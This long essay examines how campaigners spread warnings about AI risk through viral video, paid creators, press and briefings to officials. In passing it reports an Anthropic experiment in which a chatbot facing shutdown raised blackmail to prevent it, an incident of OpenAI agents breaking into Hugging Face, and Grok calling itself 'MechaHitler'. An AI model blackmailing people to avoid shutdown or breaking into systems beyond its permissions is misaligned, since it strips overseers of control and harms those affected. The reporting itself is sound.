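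By Monday, December 29, Homeland Security agents were in Minnesota. CBS News' *How a viral video prompted investigations into alleged fraud* found that many of their targets came from the video rather than from FBI tips. On Tuesday the federal government froze its child care payments to the state, about $185 million a year according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Somali-run day care in Minneapolis broken into, vandalized*. The following Monday Tim Walz, Minnesota's Democratic governor, dropped his campaign for a third term, and Shirley posted "I ENDED TIM WALZ." Within two weeks of the video, the administration had sent 2,000 agents to Minnesota for an immigration crackdown and was freezing $10 billion in funds to five Democratic-led states, according to Michigan Public's *Pro-Trump influencers take a victory lap amid fallout from viral video* (2026).

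The video's audience was much smaller than the 131 million views it had on X by December 31. On YouTube it had 2.5 million. A view on X means roughly that the post appeared on someone's screen, and the same person can produce several. Fortune (2025) reported nearly 2 million direct views in the first three days separately from tens of millions of impressions. Even if every YouTube view came from a different American, fewer than one in a hundred Americans had played the video there. Some people certainly watched it on X, but nobody outside the company can say how many stayed for all 42 minutes. The Super Bowl figure, by contrast, is the average number of people watching over the course of the game. Most Americans who heard of Shirley's allegations must have heard of them secondhand.

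Much of what followed the video was also already under way when it appeared. The FBI had been investigating fraud in a Minnesota child nutrition program since 2021, and 70 people had been charged by January 2025, according to PolitiFact. Earlier in December a federal prosecutor had estimated that half or more of $18 billion in federal money for state programs might have been stolen. Immigration agents had already begun an operation in the Twin Cities. Local journalists had reported on fraud for a decade, one of them told the Columbia Journalism Review, and the *Star Tribune* had published an explainer the week before. But child care was not among the 14 programs then under federal investigation, so the freeze on child care payments is the result most plausibly due to the video.

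The evidence in the video was thin. One manager said Shirley had come when the center was closed. State officials visited nine of the centers and found children at all but one, which had not yet opened for the day. CBS News reviewed the centers' records and found dozens of citations for safety, cleanliness and training, but no recorded evidence of fraud. Some employees received threatening calls.

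FOX 9's *MN fraud* reports that in May 2026 federal prosecutors charged the head of one of the ten centers with wire fraud and conspiracy. They alleged that she had claimed for thousands of meals she never served and had filed false paperwork with the state. Shirley may therefore have been right about at least one center, but he had not proved it, because film of an empty room could not have shown either offense. In October, Shirley became the first recipient of a new $10,000 federal reward for fraud tips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump promises cash for fraud tips as he awards right-wing YouTuber* (2026).

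Shirley's success depended heavily on allies in power. Local reporters had better evidence and had started ten years earlier, but no vice president reposted their work. Kate Starbird, who studies online rumors at the University of Washington, told Michigan Public that content like Shirley's is effective at pushing policy in the direction policymakers already want. Kellner made much the same point about terror coverage. This route to national attention also favors accusations that can be filmed, with an accused person who answers the door, and it favors speed, since people have usually made up their minds before anyone can check the claims. Renée DiResta of Georgetown University wrote that a rumor can now turn into policy faster than anyone can verify it.

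A campaigner who copied Shirley's format might not get his result. A warning that asks officials to do something costly or unwelcome would lack the amplification that made Shirley's video national news, and creators alone seldom provide that amplification. Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) reports that only 3 percent of Americans get their news solely from creators, and that the creators Americans mention most tend to be partisan commentators. A video from one of them can easily become a story about which side the commentator is on.

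### What a campaign can copy

Both dramas come from Britain, a country of about 69 million people where a handful of broadcasters still matter a great deal. Lotz classes twentieth-century public broadcasting as a mass medium in Britain and a tiny one in the United States. The last episode of *Mr Bates* reached about 15 percent of the British population in its first week. An American drama would need about 51 million viewers to match that, and none has come close in years. A British government with a majority can also pass a law in weeks if the opposition agrees, while an American bill has to get through two chambers and past the president. Netflix made *Adolescence*, which weakens the point about broadcasters, but the series produced no comparable law.

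People also remember the successes. If fifty campaigns each spend a year on a drama and one of them changes the law, everyone can name that one. The Post Office story itself failed repeatedly before *Mr Bates*. *Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published the sub-postmasters' accounts in 2009, and the BBC's main investigative program took up the case in 2015. Both had the essential facts, but neither got the country to demand action. In February 2024, seven weeks after *Mr Bates*, ITV showed *Breathtaking*, a drama about hospitals during the Covid pandemic. It was also based on real events and shown on consecutive nights, but no comparable political response followed. Broadcasters also have little commercial reason to keep trying. *Mr Bates* was the most influential British program of its year, yet Male observes that it was "judged a failure", and it reportedly lost money.

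The recent cases all concerned things that had already happened or were under way. The sub-postmasters had already gone to prison, parents could see their own children on their phones, and Shirley accused people of stealing money that was already gone. *The Day After* did make a whole country look at a future catastrophe, but that was in 1983, on one of three networks. For a danger still ahead, the nearest substitute for harm people can already see is a smaller incident of the same kind. Campaigners cannot choose when one happens, and those who warn about AI did not choose the timing of the AI incidents of 2026.

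Campaigners can prepare for a national media moment. When the British public suddenly took an interest in the Post Office, the campaigners had a court judgment, an inquiry in progress and an advisory board that had already called for mass exoneration. Ministers could promise a law within days because much of the work was done. The same program might have drawn as many viewers five years earlier, but ministers would have had no High Court judgment to act on.

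## The case for winning many small audiences through creators and clips

A campaign can prepare for a national moment and then wait years for one. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American one, prefer to start with existing audiences. They and several newer groups pay or train creators, the people and small teams who publish to their own followings on video and social platforms, to explain AI risk to those followers.

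One reason to work through creators is that their audiences trust them. Someone who scrolls past an unfamiliar charity may listen to a host they have watched for years, and the host knows which words their audience will understand. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a gathering of such creators in Berkeley, California. One, Janet Oganah, makes TikTok videos about AI and jobs. About 70 percent of her followers are women, and her audience includes people in East Africa and the African diaspora who might otherwise hear nothing from the Bay Area groups that worry about extinction.

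The other reason is ignorance. Alfour (2026) writes in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most ordinary people and policymakers have never heard of the extinction risk from AI, yet most AI policy organizations act as if the hard part were persuading them. Alfour devised ControlAI's campaign plan, and the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, also describes a "massive awareness gap".

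If people have not heard the warning, a campaign should buy time on the largest channels it can afford. If they have heard it but do not believe it, the campaign needs hosts they trust, even if those hosts have small followings.

Survey evidence on trust is mixed. The Reuters Institute finds that 15 percent of Americans get most or all of the news they need from creators, but only 3 percent rely on creators alone. For most people, creators comment on stories that someone else reported. The general public finds creators more entertaining and easier to understand than traditional media, but often less trustworthy and less impartial. Americans who rely mostly or entirely on creators are three times as likely as the general population to consider creators' news more trustworthy than the mainstream media's. These questions are about creators in general, and general distrust may not extend to individuals.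 Voters who disapprove of Congress still reelect their own representative, and a person who distrusts influencers can still believe the one she watches every evening.

### What the programs have produced

In the starkest example, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total. One video that it paid another channel to make drew 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, a popular science program run by the author Hank Green, which drew 1.8 million.

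A host can accept a sponsorship without agreeing with the sponsor's message. Green told the Post that he takes a range of views on AI seriously but leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers who listen to the warning because they trust him may also share his doubts about it.

FLI started a program to fund digital media in 2025 and had paid for 30 projects by April 2026. Its application form lists a budget of $100,000 a month. Other groups train creators instead of commissioning them. The Frame Fellowship chose 11 people from more than 150 applicants and housed them in San Francisco for eight weeks in early 2026, requiring that 60 percent of their work be about AI's effects on society. They produced over 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 each. About 60 percent of the fellows then won funding or contracts, many of them from FLI, ControlAI and similar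 organizations. That is a good result for the fellows but little evidence of public interest, because the same small group of organizations is backing the creators and buying their work.

The largest experiment took place that July, when nearly 60 creators moved into a Berkeley conference center for a month-long bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations working on extinction risk from AI, paid part of the cost. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, participants lived there free, had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and lost their place if they missed the midnight deadline. They could choose any subject. The organizers wanted creators to build real followings first, and hoped to call on the successful ones later.

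If nobody had dropped out, this would have produced around 1,800 videos. Most participants never had a viral hit. The most-watched video was a sketch about two best friends and an ex-boyfriend. The most successful video about AI, by the experienced science communicator Avisha NessAiver, corrected exaggerated claims about how much water data centers use. It had more than 6 million views and 800,000 likes, while an influential essay on the same subject had 452 likes. This is strong evidence that a short video can reach people an essay can't, but the video's message was that a popular complaint about AI is wrong.

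A less visible result may matter more. Avalon Warren, who has 1.3 million followers and mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion, made a video about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The organizers had hoped that people with established audiences would come to care about the subject and take it up in this way. The organizers have not yet published a full assessment, so outsiders can't tell how many such cases there were or what each one cost.

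### How a clip reaches a large audience

Saying that a clip "went viral" usually implies that it passed from friend to friend. Goel, Anderson and colleagues tested this in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016), using about 1.2 billion postings of links on Twitter from July 2011 to June 2012. For each video, picture, news story or petition, they built a tree connecting the first person who posted it to everyone who posted it later, by working out who had probably got it from whom.

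They then averaged the number of steps between every pair of people in the tree and called the result structural virality. Suppose 100 people post the same video. If one of them posts it first and the other 99 take it directly from her, any two of those 99 are two steps apart and the average is 1.98. If each person instead takes it from the one before, in a chain, the average is about 34. The score is therefore low when an item is broadcast from one source and high when it spreads through many small acts of sharing.

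Very few items spread far. Every ten introductions of an item led to an average of only three further postings. About 99 percent of postings came from the person who introduced the item or from someone who took it directly from that person. Only one introduction in 4,000 led to a total of 100 or more postings, and Goel and colleagues estimated that real viral hits were closer to one in a million. At that rate, a month of daily videos from 60 people should produce very few hits, although experienced creators presumably do better than the average Twitter user of 2012.

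The few large successes mostly looked like broadcasts. Among videos and pictures with at least 10,000 reposts, the median structural virality was below 3, barely above the score for a pure broadcast. Popularity was almost unrelated to structural virality, and the best predictor of an item's popularity was how many people its largest sharer reached. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) found a similar pattern on the Chinese platform Weibo. Median structural virality rose slightly with popularity, from 1.97 to 2.26, up to 3,000 reposts, then fell to 2.05 among the largest cascades, which organizations and celebrities with many followers had promoted.

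There were exceptions. Trees of similar size ranged from almost pure broadcasts to long branching ones, and petitions typically scored between 7 and 8. Goel and colleagues suspect that petitions had to spread from person to person because few accounts with huge followings posted them. But the typical case matters more to a campaigner, who would probably do better to persuade a few people with large followings than to ask thousands of viewers to pass something on. The Minnesota day care video became national news this way, after the vice president and Elon Musk promoted it.

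These Twitter data count people who posted a link, so they miss everyone who watched without posting one. They also come from a time when users mostly saw posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. An algorithmic feed can show a clip to millions of people who follow neither its maker nor anyone who shared it.

In 2025 AI in Context, the YouTube channel of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, released a video about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race to build superintelligent AI and lose control of it. Only 4 percent of the video's traffic came from outside YouTube. For the channel's next video, about the episode in which Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the figure was 1.1 percent. Hank Green told his followers to watch that second video twice so that YouTube would recommend it to everybody, but the team saw no clear rise in views afterward. The team had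 also announced the first video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, but the viewers YouTube later recommended it to clicked on it more readily than the early ones had.

On YouTube, then, the recommendation software often does the most to spread a video. This is still a broadcast in Goel and colleagues' sense, because each viewer receives the video directly from one source. A campaign might persuade Green with an argument, but it can get the software to recommend a video only by making one that people click on and keep watching. ControlAI's sponsorships also suggest that an episode on a popular channel is worth far more than a recommendation from its host.

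### Minutes per dollar

Donors who want to fund creators have to choose among them. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to do for AI safety videos what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, and compare them by what each dollar buys. Their formula is:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

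The first three terms give the total minutes people spent watching. Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or talent. It normally runs from 0.1 to 100, though an audience of only the US president might score a billion. Fidelity measures how well a minute of the video gets an important message across, compared with a minute by Robert Miles, a British YouTuber who has explained AI safety for about ten years. Alignment runs from 1, for exactly the message the donor wants to spread, to -1, for its opposite. Dividing the result by the cost, including a fair wage for unpaid work, gives a score per dollar.

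The *AI 2027* video had 8.9 million views by December 2025. It runs for a little over half an hour, and the average viewer watched 29 percent of it, for a total of about 84 million minutes. The video cost about $160,000 including staff time, which works out to 525 minutes of viewing per dollar. A donor who multiplies that figure by weights of 4 for audience quality, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for alignment would get a score of 1,050. Another donor might accept the first two weights but want a call to halt AI development, while the video only raises general alarm. If she sets alignment at 0.25, her score is about 260.

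Abramovitch and Chen compare creators with a Super Bowl advertisement that costs $8 million for 30 seconds and reaches 120 million people. That comes to 60 million viewing minutes, or 7.5 minutes per dollar, before adjusting for quality or including production costs. The table lists the advertisement alongside both AI in Context videos.

| | Super Bowl advertisement | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
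|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $8 million | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views | 120 million | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1 million | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Minutes per dollar | 7.5 | 525 | 144 |
| Views per dollar | 15 | 56 | 16 |

Per minute watched, the advertisement cost 70 times as much as the *AI 2027* video. Per view, it cost less than four times as much, and only slightly more than the MechaHitler video. So most of the creators' advantage depends on counting ten minutes from one person as equal to half a minute from each of twenty people. The ten minutes are probably better for explaining an unfamiliar argument, but reaching twenty people may be better if Alfour is right that most people have never heard of the problem.

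The advertisement also delivers its million hours in one night, to people who know that much of the country is watching, while the *AI 2027* video's viewers watched it separately over months. A campaign that buys an advertisement during the game can also be nearly certain of its audience. 80,000 Hours expected its first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. At 50,000 views of the same average length, the video would have bought about 3 minutes per dollar, less than half of what the advertisement bought. The figure of 525 comes from a hit, so a donor deciding what to fund next has to average in the videos that flop.

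### Disputed inputs and uncertain effects

Creators objected to their scores as soon as Abramovitch and Chen published them. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips from AI safety interviews on TikTok, replied that they had understated his viewing time about tenfold and overstated his costs threefold. His own figures raised his score from 18 per dollar to 389. Abramovitch answered that Trazzi's unpaid weeks had to count as a cost, as they did for everyone else. With that cost included and viewing time counted more fully, the clips came to about 160 minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality. The adjusted score is about 16 per dollar using Abramovitch's combined quality factor of 0.1, and about 160 using Trazzi's estimate of about 1.

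Robert Miles also thought his score was far too low. Abramovitch had estimated the resources behind his channel at $1 million. Miles could account for only about $300,000 in grants, and said the estimate left out his very popular appearances on another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that correcting both errors would make his work 12 to 15 times more cost-effective than the score showed. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up, which is reasonable to count but hard to measure. Abramovitch and Chen had invited corrections, and publishing the numbers was the quickest way to get them. Still, the ranking could not support a funding decision with errors this large.

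Other readers questioned the unit itself. Michael Dickens argued that the hundredth minute a person watches matters much less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first with 217 and AI in Context second with 36. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI risk called Species, defended longer videos. He said advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video because short-form creators have little power to get their viewers to do anything. Trazzi's figures for his most popular clip only partly support this. It had 1.4 million views, and about 15 percent of viewers watched to the end. Fewer than 1 percent followed him, but those 11,000 new followers are still a sizable audience for a subject most of them may never have looked for.

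Campaigners want people to change their minds, careers or votes, and time spent watching is only a proxy for that. 80,000 Hours does not know how much its videos achieve. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. At about 11 cents per hour watched, the equivalent of an hour's reading could cost anywhere from 34 cents to 34 dollars.

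Videos can also be measured by the action they prompt. In May 2025 the animator Siliconversations published "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The trick was to email one's representatives using a tool that ControlAI had built, and the whole video urged viewers to do it. By the time it had 80,000 views, it had led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A polished ControlAI collaboration with a much larger channel had 1.4 million views and reportedly produced far fewer emails. Ranking the two by minutes watched would put the less effective video first for anyone whose goal was emails to legislators. But an email is a very small act, and some people, including the policy writer Anton Leicht, doubt that public pressure would help at all.

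The traditional press may do as well as creators. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles in newspapers and magazines such as *Time*, said in reply to Abramovitch and Chen that his group gets about 254 minutes of reading per dollar. He concedes that his estimate of readership may be high because it relies mostly on circulation figures. But his is the only one of these cost estimates accompanied by data on what the audience believed. The group surveys people who have read or watched its material, and reports that on average 22 percent come to see AI as an existential risk and still do so later.

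### Titles and the pressure to alarm

Creators have to get clicks before they can explain anything, and this affects what they say. Spartz made a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which a chatbot that was about to be switched off raised blackmail as a way to prevent it. The video flopped. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper, and the video then got 10 million views. He has since moved from covering AI news toward telling stories about how superhuman AI might take over, because stories reach what he calls "the most primal caveman emotion".

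Spartz's new title had a basis in the paper. But the size of the change shows how strongly the system rewards the most alarming true detail, and other creators can see the result. 80,000 Hours, which is more cautious in tone, also tested several titles and thumbnails for each video and considers this crucial to its success.

Clips drop qualifications first. 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who Is Making Us Anxious About AI", 2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, uses the same blackmail research as its example. Headlines and short videos repeated that the model chose blackmail 96 percent of the time. They left out that the researchers had deliberately closed off every acceptable way out, and that no one had seen the behavior in ordinary use. Anyone who later learns about the setup may conclude that the warning was a trick. That would hurt a creator more than a newspaper with many other stories,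 because the strategy relies on trust between creators and their followers.

### Sponsors on both sides

Critics call these programs astroturfing, meaning a grassroots movement faked by someone with money. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. When applications opened for the July bootcamp, the investor Marc Andreessen called the movement's leadership a "lifestyle grift" fueled by unaccountable dark money. His own firm had finished an eight-week course for content creators about two weeks earlier.

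Most of the participants Transformer asked about the charge shrugged it off. One agreed that the bootcamp fits the technical definition. Another said artists have always needed somebody's resources to become known, and succeed only if people then connect with their work. That is a fair defense of the bootcamp, which did not tell anyone what to say, but a weaker one of a sponsor who supplies the script.

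In September 2026 the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying firm, which would not name its client, had offered her a large sum to tell viewers that AI will destroy humanity. According to a commentary on 虎嗅网, the firm had already chosen the papers she should cite and the fear she should show on camera. She refused. Her story rests on her word alone, and nobody has identified the client. The same commentary describes a recruitment page where Protect What's Human, a campaign linked to FLI, seeks construction workers, teachers, parents and veterans to appear in its material.

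The AI industry uses the same methods and probably has more money. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the launch of Build American AI, an offshoot of the industry's main political fund that would run advertisements for federal rather than state regulation. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* repeats a *WIRED* report that people linked to the group were paying influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. The Chinese commentary puts the price at $5,000 a post.

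A larger case came to light in November 2026. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that marketers had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X, over more than a year, to share articles that mostly favored the AI industry, including defenses of chip sales to China and attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, though one was identified as an advertisement and named Build American AI. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) reports that the campaign also attacked Anthropic. Model Republic has ties to a group that campaigns against AI companies, and it infers most of the payments from patterns in the posts.

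Viewers have little chance of telling which messages somebody paid for. *Turning Trust to Transactions* (Sun, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined 2 million YouTube videos from nearly 540,000 creators over ten years. Most of the videos with affiliate links, which earn the creator a commission on sales, failed to meet American standards for disclosure. Those videos advertised products, but creators who hide commissions may be no more open about political clients. Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026) reports that YouTube shut down 20 channels after the outlet exposed a network of actors who read scripts while posing as independent pundits.

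ControlAI's arrangement with *SciShow* was open, and Green discussed it with a reporter. But people who hear about secret payments on both sides may not keep track of who disclosed what. Each exposed secret payment makes it easier to dismiss a sincere creator as a hired one, and groups that want to use creators' credibility have the most to lose.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Reaching people through creators also lets a campaign tell each audience something different. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who now work on AI safety, suggests how different the messages might need to be. On October 20 and 21, 2025, the foundation showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI, drawn from a set of 18, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons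 of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would make them most want to act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that would make them least want to.

Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Scores for the messages about children varied least, so that theme seems to work however a campaign words it. Trippenbach and colleagues say existential risk did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They argue that nuclear war was different in 1983 because many viewers of *The Day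 After* could remember bombed cities.

The test supports weaker conclusions than its ranking suggests. Asking people to choose between messages shows only which is stronger, so even the weakest might move many people. With three messages per theme, one badly worded sentence can drag down the average, as happened with mental health. People also said what would make them act, but nobody checked whether they did. In focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs to politics, and thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the theme that won the test, may therefore be a poor route to legislation. The children theme, which came close behind, does not have this problem.

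The creators in Berkeley were free to tailor their messages but mostly did not. Ronny Fernandez, one of the bootcamp's organizers, said he would encourage participants to make videos against taking extinction seriously if they felt that way, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and found none that argued this. Participants made posters for a protest in San Francisco that month, warning that "even the CEOs will die". One participant, an opera singer, said the march gave her the same "ick" her friends feel when AI comes up. The reporter thinks most people resent Silicon Valley intruding on their lives, and that reaching them might mean letting people who do not yet care about extinction take the lead. CJ the X, a video essayist who advised the program, keeps telling the organizers that they need to be "losing control of the narrative".

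If the organizers followed that advice, they would risk splitting the message as well as the audience. Suppose ten creators each reach a different 3 percent of the country. If all ten ask for the same law, legislators face one demand from 30 percent of the public. But if parents hear about chatbots, workers about layoffs and science fans about extinction, each demand may have at most 10 or 12 percent of the public behind it.

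People who worry about AI for different reasons can still make the same request. FLI points to a declaration on AI policy that calls for humans to stay in charge and for companies to be accountable. Its supporters include Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, labor unions and a conservative think tank. The demands are broad, and many of the signatories do not share the fear of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that worry about everyday harms will build demand for deeper controls on AI. Their test cannot show whether it would, because they did not ask whether someone who signs a petition about children and chatbots would go on to support limits on superintelligence. Legislators could give parents and workers the age checks and retraining schemes they asked for without changing the race to build superintelligence.

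## The case for reaching decision-makers first

Some people who worry about AI think a few hundred officials, advisers, journalists and executives will decide what happens to advanced AI, and that an hour with the right one does more than a million views. They would rather skip parents, workers and science fans and use elite channels, meaning private briefings, specialist publications and the podcasts that officials follow. Carson and Schell offer some support for this, since both started with the small readership of *The New Yorker*.

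### How opinions travel

The oldest academic support for this view is the two-step flow. In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the presidential campaign. They had expected radio and newspapers to change votes, but few people switched, and those who did often mentioned talking with someone. Lazarsfeld's team proposed that ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely, and from them to everyone else. Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the idea in *Personal Influence* (1955), which drew on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. Interviewers asked them who had influenced their political opinions and their choices of groceries, clothes and films.

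This is weaker support for lobbying than it seems, because Decatur's opinion leaders were mostly relatives, friends and neighbors. They came from every social level, and the women others consulted about films were seldom the ones they consulted about politics. The theory applies to a trusted TikTok creator at least as well as to a senator.

The political scientist John Zaller was writing about senators. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he argued that most people form political opinions from cues given by politicians, officials, journalists and experts. A message has to reach a person, and the person then has to accept it:

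Chance of a changed opinion = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also quicker to recognize and reject those from the other side. Suppose inattentive people have a 10 percent chance of receiving a message and an 80 percent chance of accepting it if they do. For moderately attentive people the chances are 50 and 60 percent, and for the most attentive they are 90 and 20 percent. The message then has an 8, 30 and 18 percent chance of changing their opinions, so moderately attentive people are the most likely to be persuaded.

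When leaders of both parties agree, attentive people on both sides have no reason to resist their position. In 1964, when leaders of both parties backed the Vietnam War, support for it rose with political awareness among both liberals and conservatives. By 1970 the leaders had split, and well-informed liberals and conservatives had split with them. This implies that it matters a great deal which prominent politicians are first to take up a warning about AI. If they all come from one party, the other party's most attentive voters learn to distrust the warning.

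Zaller assumes that leaders set the agenda. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Who Leads? Who Follows?*, using tweets from 2013 and 2014 by members of Congress, news organizations and several groups of citizens. The researchers used software to sort the tweets by topic, measured each group's daily attention to each topic, and checked whether a rise in one group's attention predicted a later rise in another's. Legislators were more likely to follow the public than to lead it, even after the researchers accounted for news coverage. But they responded more to their own party's supporters than to the public at large.

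That result counts against a strategy built only on briefings, but it doesn't show that a campaign needs to reach the whole country. The people legislators followed most were committed partisans, a fairly small audience. The study also measured what legislators talked about rather than how they voted, and it doesn't establish that public attention caused the rise in theirs. It also covered subjects that people were already discussing. If most people have never heard of the extinction risk from AI, legislators have little public attention to follow, and a briefing may be the only way to start.

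### Two assets a movement could waste

Leicht makes the fullest case against going to the public in his September 2025 essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He thinks people who warn about AI have two assets that a popular movement could waste: the credibility of their experts and broad, mild public support for regulation.

The public support is useful because politicians believe it is real. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht credits opponents such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who convinced colleagues that ordinary conservatives objected. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year organizing those conservatives, he argues, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the objections as manufactured. A politician who sees 5,000 protesters infers that many more people share their view, but she can't infer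 that if somebody paid to assemble the crowd.

The experts' credibility is at risk because few outsiders can tell a careful research group from a protest group, especially when the same donors fund both. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only if people see the two as clearly separate.

Leicht also doubts that a movement could keep asking for the right thing. Technical change has already made some demands obsolete, such as a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A small group of specialists can drop such a demand quickly, but people who have marched for it may feel betrayed. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can count deaths and see what works, whereas nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction.

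In a wider coalition, existential risk could drop out of the demands. In *Press Play To Continue* (spring 2026), Leicht points out that labor and environmental groups have bigger lobbies and more voters behind them. When the coalition has to compromise, it will probably give up the complicated demands that matter only to people worried about catastrophe, such as limits on what companies develop internally or an international treaty. He thinks a pause without a treaty would be worse than no pause, since the work would move to places where American voters have no say.

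In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that once AI becomes a leading political issue, its regulation will depend more on the state of the economy than on the merits of any proposal. For policies that need precision, he recommends keeping salience (how important people think an issue is compared with others) low and seeking quiet compromise between the industry and its critics. He admits that this delays the public's say, which troubles him, but he thinks elected representatives are entitled to try first and let voters judge the result.

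Leicht's own best example counts against him, because loud public opposition defeated the ban on state laws. He replies that such opposition works well for stopping a bill but poorly for writing one. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply posted on a forum, objects that he imagines activists with exactly enough power to do damage but too little to get what they want. It adds that a movement against AI is forming anyway, so people who fear extinction should join and try to steer it. Leicht agrees that the movement is coming, but he expects the steering to fail and the association to hurt their cause.

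Humans First, a campaign launched in March 2026, bears out part of his warning. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, incubated the group and gave it a loan. The group had a right wing and a left wing, and was supposed to show that AI was too important for party politics. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, the cross-party experiment ended a month after a meeting in a New York church hall. The article also raises the question of whether the group's conservative leader might be the front for a movement started by effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement funds much AI safety work.

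### What briefings have led to

Persuading officials directly has produced policy. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute and the safety testing rules in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. But Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its act. A policy won by persuading a few officials can disappear when those officials leave.

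ControlAI, the group that sponsored *SciShow*, has tried to persuade many legislators. Between late 2024 and May 2025, one of its staff, Leticia García Martínez, briefed more than 70 British politicians, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In December 2025, the *Guardian* reported that more than 100 parliamentarians were calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By early 2026, according to Alfour, the group had briefed over 150 and won the public support of 112.

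That is a high rate of success for a small staff, and it fits the claim that many politicians had never heard the argument. But people who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse, and signing a statement is easy. In its 2024 manifesto, the governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the time the hundredth supporter signed. Ministers control most of Parliament's time, so 112 supporters, many of them in the House of Lords, can't force a vote on their own.

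Vice President JD Vance is the most senior person known to have read one of these warnings. *AI 2027* appeared online in April 2025. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, on his podcast, and then interviewed Vance in May. Vance said he had read the scenario and was worried about such things. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be slipping out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

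Three months earlier, in Paris, Vance had told other governments that he was there to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety, so the interview marks at least a change of tone, though a change of policy is hard to find. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 was mainly about removing rules and winning a race. It also called for research into understanding and controlling AI systems, but no public evidence connects that passage to Vance's reading. A few months before the interview, *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* had argued that officials like Vance had already made up their minds and that campaigners should inform the general public instead. Vance was more open to the argument than that essay predicted, but his reply about China suggests that hearing a warning was not enough to change what he thought the country could do.

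Bernie Sanders's briefing had the most visible follow-up. In February 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and other researchers briefed the senator on superintelligent AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, and Soares, its president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a bestseller whose title states its thesis. Sanders released a nine-minute video of the meeting, and a two-minute version went viral on X, according to MIRI (2026). That same month, he said at Stanford that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the speed and scale of what was coming (Gambino, *‘Slow this thing down’*, *Guardian*).

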